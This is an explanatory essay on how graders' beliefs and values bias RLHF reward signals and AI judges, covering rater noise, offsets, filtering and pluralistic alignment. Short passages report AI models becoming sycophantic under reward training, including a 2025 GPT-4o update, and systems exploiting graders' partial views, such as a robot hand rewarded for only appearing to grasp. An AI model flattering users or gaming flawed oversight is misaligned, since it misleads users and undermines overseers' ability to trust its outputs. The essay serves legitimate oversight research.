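# Grader worldview mismatch as a source of systematic error in AI oversight

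## What graders do and how their outlook can shift a score

AI developers need to tell good outputs from bad ones. Sometimes a mechanical check is enough, such as running a program against its tests. Most of what people ask a chatbot for can't be checked this way, so developers rely on graders. A grader may be a person paid or recruited to score answers (a rater), an expert in the subject, or another AI model (an AI judge). Their grades shape the model during training and later provide much of the evidence about how capable or safe it is.

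Graders judge outputs using the facts they know and their own values and concepts. When an output relies on premises that its grader rejects or does not know, the score reflects the grader's outlook as well as the output's quality. "Worldview mismatch" describes this situation. How much damage it does depends on what happens to the score afterward.

### From a comparison to a trained model

After its initial training, a language model continues text, reproducing the harmful or useless patterns in its training data along with the good ones. Developers usually correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps.

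A rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce such finer-grained ratings to a win or loss before training on them. Professional workforces now produce this data for the most popular models, usually through outside vendors who deliver it in weekly batches.

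The developer decides who qualifies as a rater and how to check the raters' work. One check compares a rater's verdicts with gold labels, the answers the designers treat as correct. Another measures inter-rater agreement, or how often raters give the same verdict. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developer then combines their verdicts, for instance by majority.

Developers then use the combined verdicts to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how graders would score an answer they have never seen. It gives each answer a score, r. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the predicted chance that a grader prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the two scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's score is one point higher, it is about 73%.

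In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an ongoing process in production, with developers updating the preference data and the reward models. The raters judge only a limited number of pairs, and the reward model extends their judgments, good and bad, to everything the language model writes afterwards.

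### AI judges

AI models now do a good deal of the grading. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models rank possible responses, and the company can use these rankings to train later versions. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback instead of human data to save money, and that nobody outside the leading developers knows how much of each those developers use.

For open-ended tasks, the AI judge often scores an answer against a weighted checklist. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the procedure. For each criterion, the judge receives the prompt, the answer and that criterion, and returns true or false. If all the weights are positive, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. An answer that meets criteria weighted 3 and 1 and misses one weighted 2 earns 4/6, or about 0.67. The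 judge's outlook can influence its verdicts, and the outlook of whoever wrote the checklist can influence what the judge is asked to check.

The same model may grade a system during training and again in the final evaluation. In the *MatrixReward* (2026) experiments, one AI model wrote three to five criteria for each prompt, and a second model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) applied them to produce the training reward. The second model also scored the finished system on four public benchmarks. This setup can show whether training raised the judge's scores, but not whether the judge is biased, because any bias would affect both the training reward and the benchmark scores.

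Safety testing also depends on graders. *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test of how well AI judges spot unsafe conversations with companion chatbots, found that earlier work on safety judging typically used a single model as the judge and seldom examined its reliability. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI combines automated evaluations before a release with expert testers and small trials on real users, whose thumbs-up ratings also serve as grades.

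### Four ways a mismatch enters a score

In one invented case, a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her ailing father into a care home. The chatbot argues that children owe their parents care in old age, considers the harm to her career and marriage, and recommends that she take him in. In a second invented case, a user asks whether the sun reaches its highest point later in Reno, Nevada, or in Los Angeles. The chatbot correctly answers Reno, by about six minutes, because Reno is further west. Many people would guess Los Angeles because Nevada is inland of California.

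A grader who does not know the premise, such as where Reno is, cannot check the answer against it, so the score depends on habit or instructions. A generous grader accepts the claim, while a strict one marks it down as unsupported. The problem is worse with harder material. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where the grader sees every line but lacks the competence to tell whether the proof is correct.

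A grader who is confident but mistaken about the geography of the American West will instead reject the premise, and will probably mark the true answer wrong with no sense of having guessed. AI judges do something similar. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave thirteen of them a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, with instructions to mark the candidate against the reference. They then swapped the reference for a false one that contradicted what the judge had learned in training. On a set of science questions with randomly swapped references, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop nearly vanished when the swapped reference matched the judge's own belief, so the judges could follow the procedure and were overriding it. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from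 97.6% to 95.3% on the same test. Because the references were false, a judge that ignored them was at least right about the world. The experiment therefore shows that belief can override instructions, but it does not measure how often a judge's belief is wrong.

Graders can disagree about the elder-care answer without disagreeing about any fact. A grader may know that many people recognise a duty to parents, follow the argument, and still put the daughter's independence first. Outlooks on this differ between countries. In interviews conducted in China in 2018, 62% of respondents strongly agreed and another 36.2% agreed that caring for an ill parent is a child's duty (World Values Survey, 2023). On a similar question about long-term care, the Institute for Family Studies reports 93% agreement in Georgia and 16% in the Netherlands. A company that hired all its raters in one of these countries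 would get a different reward model from a company that hired them in another, even if both groups were careful and sincere.

Finally, a grader may share every premise and still misunderstand what the AI did. Lang and Forré recount an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. Their values and their idea of grasping were fine, but the camera angle misled them into rewarding the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose crediting such feedback to the behaviour the grader believed had happened, so that a rating of "good" would count towards grasping rather than hovering. This requires a model of what the grader believed, which is hard to get. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists partial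 views of this kind among the limits of human oversight, and notes that a system in training can learn to exploit them.

One score can reflect several of these problems. A grader who dislikes the elder-care advice may also misread it as telling the woman to quit her job. The problems still need different remedies. A map can correct the Reno score and a second camera can correct the robot hand's score, but no similar tool can settle a disagreement about what children owe their parents.

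### Noise, offset and the limits of averaging

Suppose for now that an output has a true quality, q. A grader's score can then be written as

score = q + b + e

where b is an offset shared by graders of one outlook and e is individual noise. Noise covers mood, haste, a misread line, anything that varies at random from grader to grader or from one occasion to the next. It averages zero and has a typical size σ (its standard deviation). An offset leans the same way each time, which makes it a systematic error.

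Now let n graders of the same outlook score the output independently, and take the average. The noise partly cancels, and its variance falls from σ² to σ²/n. The offset is identical in every score, so it passes into the average untouched. The mean squared error of the average is therefore

b² + σ²/n.

Suppose the elder-care answer deserves 8 out of 10, and graders who reject its premise mark it down by two points on average, so b = −2. If σ = 2, the mean squared error with one grader is 4 + 4 = 8, and its square root, the typical error, is 2.83 points. With 25 graders, the mean squared error is 4 + 4/25 = 4.16, and the typical error is 2.04 points. Adding those 24 graders reduces the typical error by 0.79 points. Adding a million more would reduce it by only about another 0.04, because the average score converges on 6 instead of 8, so the error can never fall below 2.

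A mixed panel does better, but only in proportion to the mix. If half its members carry the offset and the other half have none, the average still errs by 1 point however large the panel grows. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, derive the general rule: when a fraction f of the labels carries a shift δ, the average moves by f × δ. Their concern is raters whose judgment shifts under distressing working conditions, and they present it as a hypothesis still to be tested, but the arithmetic is the same for an outlook. (Graders whose random errors overlap also carry less information than their number suggests, which is a separate problem.)

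The usual quality checks can miss the offset. Graders who share an outlook scatter around 6 as tightly as unbiased graders would scatter around 8, so their measured agreement is just as high. Gold labels reveal the offset only if the people who wrote them have a different outlook from the graders.

RLHF compares outputs, so a grading error that shifted every score equally would cancel out. *CogEvol* (2026), on training a model to generate interactive teaching pages, used an automated reward as both training signal and benchmark scorer. The developers checked it against people who rated 128 pages without seeing the reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. If the reward had scored every page 0.29 too high, the ranking would have stayed the same. But the paper describes the divergence as occurring at hard failures, and inflating the scores of failures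 in particular distorts a ranking. Worldview mismatch is also uneven, because it lowers the score of an answer based on filial duty but not that of a rival answer recommending a care home.

### Why training on the scores matters more

When a wrong score is used in training data rather than as a benchmark result, it affects the model's later outputs as well as misdescribing the one that was graded. If the error is systematic, each further example reinforces it.

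Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how training can amplify a small lean shared by raters. In their example, unbiased raters would choose two answers equally often, but the shared lean moves the split to 53–47. A reward model that fits this data exactly gives the favoured answer a lead of about 0.12. Training then multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, an illustrative value, the factor is about 3.3, so a lean that would be hard to spot in the raters' choices turns an even split in the model's answers into roughly 77–23. The calculation assumes a perfect fit and a perfect optimiser, and nobody has measured the corresponding figures in a commercial system.

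Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, come closer to a test. They prove that light training pressure makes sycophancy, defined here as endorsing a user's false belief, more common when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. To see how often that happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. They then drew several replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest, so the effect of optimisation depended on which kind of reply the reward model already favoured.

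The source of that lean is less certain. Raters may favour agreement out of courtesy to the user. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that some of it is self-agreement, in which a rater who shares the user's misconception prefers the answer that confirms it. This would be the simplest form of worldview mismatch. Their analysis also offers some reassurance, because training has little to amplify when the starting model almost never gives the false answer.

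On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reported that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, even validating doubts and fuelling anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the shift, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified it. Some expert testers had felt before release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI overrode them because users in trials had liked it, a form of approval similar to the ratings used in training.

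*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that wrongly high scores reinforce bad behaviour, while wrongly low ones mainly slow learning down. Comparing answers blurs this distinction, because marking down the true answer about Reno also marks up the false one beside it. A model trained by graders with the mistaken map would learn to say Los Angeles. It might also learn the broader and worse lesson that surprising true answers lose points.

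### Three views of the same low score

The discussion so far has assumed a true quality q from which scores depart, and the main views of grader disagreement differ over that assumption. In the elder-care example, some graders gave the answer an 8 and others gave it a 6.

On the view that most disagreement between graders is noise, there is one right score, and graders miss it because they are careless, their instructions are vague or they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of how RLHF measures preferences, note that the standard pipeline rests on the assumption that aggregation will recover the true signal. A mis-score is then a score that differs from the one careful, repeated grading would converge on.

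People who think graders can legitimately disagree would accept both the 8 and the 6 as accurate reports of what different people value, particularly if raters have some authority over how a model should behave and are not just reporting a fact. They would consider the average of 7 a mis-score if a developer presented it as everyone's judgment.

The third view is that graders' beliefs can make them miss the truth. On this view, a score is wrong whenever a false belief or a gap in knowledge moved it away from what the output deserved, even if every grader agreed. The Reno answer clearly fits that description, but the elder-care answer fits only if there is a truth about what children owe their parents.

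## The view that most disagreement is noise

One reason to treat disagreement between raters as noise is that raters often disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked. One answer in each pair was written with access to their personal details. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better".

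Raters with identical views can still disagree often if each makes occasional mistakes. In a rough model, each rater has a settled view of which of two answers is better, reports it with probability p, and otherwise chooses the other answer by mistake. A rater who judges the same pair twice gives the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Two raters with identical views would agree at the same rate, so their verdicts would conflict 32% of the time.

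Experts agree at about this level. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time on average. Noise as large as in the memory study could account for all the disagreement. The tasks were different and ten people is a small sample, so this shows only that noise might be large enough.

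Known differences between raters add little. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, and the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in scores. (Li and colleagues still regard that share as systematic, and outlooks can differ in ways their questionnaires didn't cover.)

### Screening, gold labels and votes

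If disagreement is mostly noise, it makes sense to remove careless raters and average the remaining ratings. The memory researchers discarded 151 of their 972 original judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. They then used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model, because the slight ones repeated poorly.

Gold labels offer another check on raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe the usual ways to produce them. Researchers may collect several labels for an item, treat the most common one as the truth and discard the others. They may instead have the raters discuss each conflict, or ask one more person to break the tie. Some drop the items that cause the most disagreement because they assume these are too hard. A gold label is therefore often the label chosen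 by an earlier majority, and a rater who fails the check may simply have disagreed with that majority.

Asking a rater the same question twice lets researchers compare the two answers. In their critique *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. Current preference datasets typically don't include repeated items.

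Majority voting reduces the remaining slips. If each rater is right 80% of the time and the slips are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right about 90% of the time and a vote of five about 94%.

Training can also absorb some random error. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped preferred and rejected answers in a public dataset, then trained two small reward models on it. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model still ranked more than 61% of pairs correctly, although swapping 16% was enough to halve the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers. Random swaps pull preferences toward an even split without favouring the rejected answers. When Wu confined the 30% to the closest pairs, the swaps nearly destroyed the signal. Raters are also least consistent on close pairs, so their real mistakes probably do more damage than evenly scattered ones.

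### Agreement corrected for chance

Developers often set a minimum level of inter-rater agreement before they trust a dataset. Raw agreement is a poor guide, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

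Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. They both accept 45, both reject 25, and disagree on 30. Each rater accepts 60 in total. Observed agreement is 0.70. By chance they would both accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the answers and both reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.52. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.38.

Agreement among the report-writing experts was 0.43 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. It was higher on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35). Carelessness alone would not predict this difference unless the experts were more careless about the arts, but someone who holds the noise view can answer that the question was vaguer for the arts.

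Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if one label dominates. Kraus and Kroll compared two automatic filters for controversial questions that gave the same verdict on 87% of 7,795 items. Because both filters left most items unflagged, chance alone would produce almost as much agreement, and kappa was only 0.09. In a more extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, so kappa was 0 and a fixed threshold would have rejected the raters over a single disagreement.

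### Preferences that may not exist

The noise view most easily explains disagreement caused by careless raters. Ghafouri and colleagues make a more radical argument, that some recorded preferences don't correspond to any opinion the rater holds. They find that the standard pipeline assumes that people have preferences about the outputs, that the rating task captures those preferences, and that aggregation recovers the true signal. They dispute the first two assumptions, while critics who think graders differ legitimately usually dispute the third.

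People who hold this view borrow their evidence from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on many policy questions, many respondents' answers barely correlated with the answers they gave months later. He called such answers non-attitudes because they came from people who had no opinion but gave one anyway. Other preferences form on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate.

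People can also be inconsistent when they score chatbot replies. In PRISM, a public dataset of scored chatbot conversations, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as task errors and one as a real but unsettled opinion. These classifications are interpretations, and the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

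Wu tested whether raters would recognise their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Raters failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised details found only in the rejected answer. The page didn't show the other answer for comparison, so some of the missed swaps may reflect poor memory for unfamiliar text, and raters could still have had good reasons for their original choices.

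Wording effects are harder to call noise. Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from Li and colleagues to compare three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. One pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater gave the two versions harm scores of 100 and 0. The group averages also differed (79.6 and 64.7), so the wording moved raters in a shared direction, and averaging over more raters would not have removed the effect. On a pair about finding software weaknesses, 22% of raters shifted by more than 30 points, but the individual shifts cancelled out and the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3).

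### The 18.6% label-flip result

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters "flips majority harm classifications for 18.6% of prompts". If removing those raters amounted to removing noise, then noise would have changed the majority harm label for almost one prompt in five.

The data are again the 150 prompts and 100 raters of Li and colleagues. No rater saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. Three AI models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

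inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores.

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means grouping by theme makes no difference. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, with 50 out of 100 as the cut-off.

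The appendix to Li and colleagues' paper gives smaller numbers than the headline 18.6%. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. Only the two counts added together, 28, come close to 18.6%, so filtering out inconsistent raters seems to flip about one label in nine. Neither count is compared with a random split of the raters. Li and colleagues also chose prompts to provoke disagreement, aiming for 64% in the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can move a prompt across the cut-off. Ordinary preference data would probably show fewer flips.

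The ratio is also a doubtful measure of noise. The consistent half scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average, whereas pure noise would have left the two halves with similar averages. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable raters lean permissive. But a rater who sees a large difference between asking about self-harm to prevent it and asking for methods will give widely spread scores within that theme, while one who scores everything about self-harm near 90 will look consistent. The filter may therefore have selected people who judge a prompt by its topic, which is a difference in outlook. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, however, so the filter did not obviously single out a social group. Whether such filtering improves a reward model is still unknown.

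### Sorting the task before the raters

Kraus and Kroll try to apply the noise view only to the tasks that suit it. They place labelling tasks on a scale. Tasks at one end concern content anyone can observe, such as how often a name occurs in a document, and disagreement on them means somebody made a mistake. Tasks in the middle, such as labelling a blurry image, can be defined well by instructions but still contain real ambiguity. Tasks at the far end, such as identifying sexist language, require raters to use their own beliefs and experience. Disagreement on these tasks carries information, and Kraus and Kroll want researchers to preserve it.

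They recommend running a small pilot before the main study, then examining each disagreement to see whether the design, the instructions or the raters' personal judgment caused it. Clearer instructions, practice rounds and shorter sessions should reduce disagreement from the first two causes. Any disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect a real difference between raters.

Instructions can also be too strict. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified violence on television and worked hard to get their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they had learned to apply a definition that few viewers would accept. It put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

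The method works less well when one answer belongs at both ends of the scale. The elder-care answer might misstate what a care home costs and also rest on a view of filial duty. A single overall score mixes the two, so graders would need to answer separate questions about the facts and the advice before anyone could tell which disagreements were mistakes.

### A shared mood

The distress that concerns Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk could affect many raters at once, because raters at the same vendor may read the same disturbing material under the same quotas. Strain could carry over from safety labelling into preference work, or build up during preference work that includes prompts about abuse and self-harm. The hypothesis is that strained raters come to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional validation and delay practical advice.

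This remains untested. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels. The most direct of their five predictions is that raters favor validating replies more as their cumulative exposure grows, but checking this requires records that only developers and their vendors hold. The proposed pilot would measure the style of public models' replies, but it could not show that rater strain caused that style.

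If the hypothesis is right, asking a rater the same question twice might miss the effect, because a rater who is exhausted both times can give the same skewed answer. Asking again once the rater is well rested would be more informative.

### What asking twice can detect

A stable outlook is even harder to detect this way. In the notation used earlier, a rater's first score is q + b + e₁ and the second is q + b + e₂. The offset b cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving e₁ − e₂. Asking twice therefore measures noise but not a steady lean. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass, even if the developer meant something else.

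Repeat questions can still test the noise view if several raters answer the same items twice. If two raters agree with each other as often as each repeats their own answer, differences in outlook add nothing to their disagreement. If they agree with each other less often, slips cannot explain the gap. Neither the memory study nor the harm ratings allow this comparison, because participants in the memory study judged answers to their own questions and the harm raters saw each prompt only once.

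The choice of filter also determines which raters stay in the workforce. In an invented example, most raters share one outlook and a minority hold another, and the two groups' views are opposed on 30% of two-way comparisons. Careful raters report their own view 90% of the time and careless ones 75%. The majority verdict always matches the larger group's view.

| Rater | Matches the majority | Repeats own verdict |
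|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority outlook | 90% | 82% |
| Careless, majority outlook | 75% | 62.5% |
| Careful, minority outlook | 66% | 82% |

A developer who requires 70% agreement with the majority keeps the careless rater and dismisses the careful one from the minority. Requiring 70% self-consistency does the reverse. With these numbers, the majority filter dismisses careful minority raters once more than 25% of the test items depend on outlook. If the developer tests raters only on items where the outlooks agree, both careful groups pass.

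Filtering raters by self-consistency is safe for those with minority views only if they hold their views as firmly as everyone else. A rater torn between a parent's needs and a daughter's independence may answer differently on different days, yet have thought harder about the question than a colleague whose answer never changes. The filter also keeps raters who are consistently wrong. A rater who believes Los Angeles lies west of Reno will repeat the mistake every time, and if most raters share that belief, a majority filter will remove the ones who answer correctly.

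## The view that graders differ legitimately

Many researchers hold that, on a wide range of questions, a rater who gives the same answer twice is stating an opinion rather than repeating a mistake, and that careful graders can disagree without any of them being wrong. On this view, the error comes from reducing their answers to one. If 55% of graders want the chatbot to recommend a care home and 45% want it to recommend that the daughter take her father in, a majority label records only the care home, and a model trained on that label cannot learn that the graders were almost evenly divided.

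### From labelling disputes to pluralistic alignment

Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early case for this view in *Truth Is a Lie*, using medical text. They asked raters what relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence naming antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus. Raters split over a sentence about using DDT on typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, because it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease. The split therefore provided information about the sentence. Aroyo and Welty still screened out careless workers, but less strictly than a majority filter would. They counted workers as low quality only if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and also failed to agree with any other worker, so a minority whose members agreed with one another would pass.

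*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to mistakes caused by inattention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right, but accepts that a single gold label makes sense for questions such as whether a picture contains a bird.

Researchers call the broader approach perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) explains that weak perspectivists may give raters unequal weight but still produce one label, while strong perspectivists keep the whole distribution of labels. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), combined labels often misrepresent a population's opinions even when the raters are diverse, so hiring a more varied workforce is no substitute for perspectivism.

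*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier that makes the choice of raters explicit. It predicts how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women drawn evenly from four ethnic groups. The system then picks matching raters and combines their predicted verdicts, repeating the draw to check how stable the outcome is. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for detecting toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The trial could not show that the new classifications were better, because on this view no neutral label exists to compare them with.

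Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, carried the idea over from labels to the behaviour of AI models. They describe three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) It would set out the case for a care home and the case against.
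- A steerable model argues from whichever outlook the user requests.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

A one-sided answer about the father could be right for a steerable model and wrong for an Overton-pluralistic one, so graders need to know which kind the developer wants. Personalisation is a separate goal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can suit an individual user without covering the range of views in the population.

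Sorensen and colleagues also compared models before and after alignment training on multiple-choice opinion questions. For Gemma 7B, the distance between the model's answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 means identical distributions. For GPT-3, it rose only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42. The distance rose for nearly every model they tested, though these models date from 2024 or earlier.

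The share of disagreement that is legitimate is harder to establish. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure labelling error. The noise view could also explain some of the rest, because ambiguous prompts produce disagreement too, and someone who holds that view would fix the prompt. The paper acknowledges that separating errors from real differences remains difficult in practice.

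Reward models seem to predict preferences less well when several answers are acceptable. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sorted 150 pairs of answers by whether the prompt had a single correct answer. Three raters estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. A popular public reward model's predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on the others. The test was small and relied on three raters' guesses about what the public would prefer.

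### Three roles for a rater

Whether a dissenting rater has made a mistake depends on what the developer hired raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system behaves, as representatives of the public. Each role calls for a different workforce and different checks.

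| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' gold labels, inter-rater agreement | One verdict, with dissent treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Inter-rater agreement | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share on each side |
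| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A rule that is fair, with majority vote as a starting point |

Suppose seven of ten raters answer the elder-care question by preferring the care home, and three prefer that the daughter take her father in. If the raters are extending the designers' judgment and the designers side with the three, the seven made a mistake and the designers can overrule them. If there is a moral fact about what children owe their parents and the raters are evidence of it, some of the raters are wrong, and the seven are more likely to be right provided the raters judge independently and do better than chance. If the raters are evidence of what a community thinks, the 7–3 split is the finding, and recording only "care home" would lose that information. If the raters have the authority to decide the question, the three were outvoted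 but made no error, and the developer still has to justify letting a majority decide.

The wording of instructions can push raters towards one role. "Which best fits company policy?" prompts them to imitate the designers, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks for evidence about a community. "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" makes them decision-makers. Many real instructions don't specify a role, so raters working on the same task may be answering different questions. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low. If so, some of the apparent noise comes from the developer's instructions.

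The published methods differ in the same way. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter raters by agreement. Coyne classes OpenAI's method as extension, Anthropic's as evidence, and jury learning as authority.

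Authority is the hardest role to claim. In Coyne's account, a lone rater has none. Authority comes from selecting raters randomly or representatively and from the designers agreeing to be bound by the result. Few vendor workforces are likely to meet those conditions. A company that selects raters for agreeing with it cannot present their verdicts as the public's, and Coyne warns that doing so can disguise who is responsible for the model's behaviour.

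AI judges can combine several roles. In constitutional AI, a model ranks answers using written principles, through which the designers extend their own judgment. The model applies these principles using patterns from its training data, which may reflect community standards, moral reasoning or both. In a variant, collective constitutional AI, a representative group chooses the principles, which gives the process some claim to authority.

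### How a vote loses a minority

Even a representative sample can produce a result that serves people badly, because a vote records which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and everyone votes for the one they value more.

| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 40% of raters | 0 | 1 | B |

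A wins by 60 to 40, but its average value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, while B's is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. Choosing A over B gives each person in the majority 0.1 more value and each person in the minority 1 less.

Training can then enlarge the majority's lead, as in the earlier example of a 53–47 split. Under the same assumptions, after a 60–40 split in favor of A, a model that originally gave A and B equally often would give A about 98% of the time.

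*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how this might happen to a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This spares most users a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

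Averages have problems too, since they assume that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. One alternative is to choose the answer that is best for the worst-off group, which would also be B here. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparison data cannot support that rule, because comparisons reveal the differences between a group's scores but not where its scale starts. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves the ranking by average unchanged, but it can change which group looks worst off.

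### What preference training computes

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers an answer to the others in the set. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority preference on some pairs. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

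The result follows from how the Bradley-Terry model fits data. At the best fit, an answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed win rate:

average over b of 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))) = average over b of p(a beats b).

The left side rises with r(a), so the answer with the higher observed win rate must receive the higher score.

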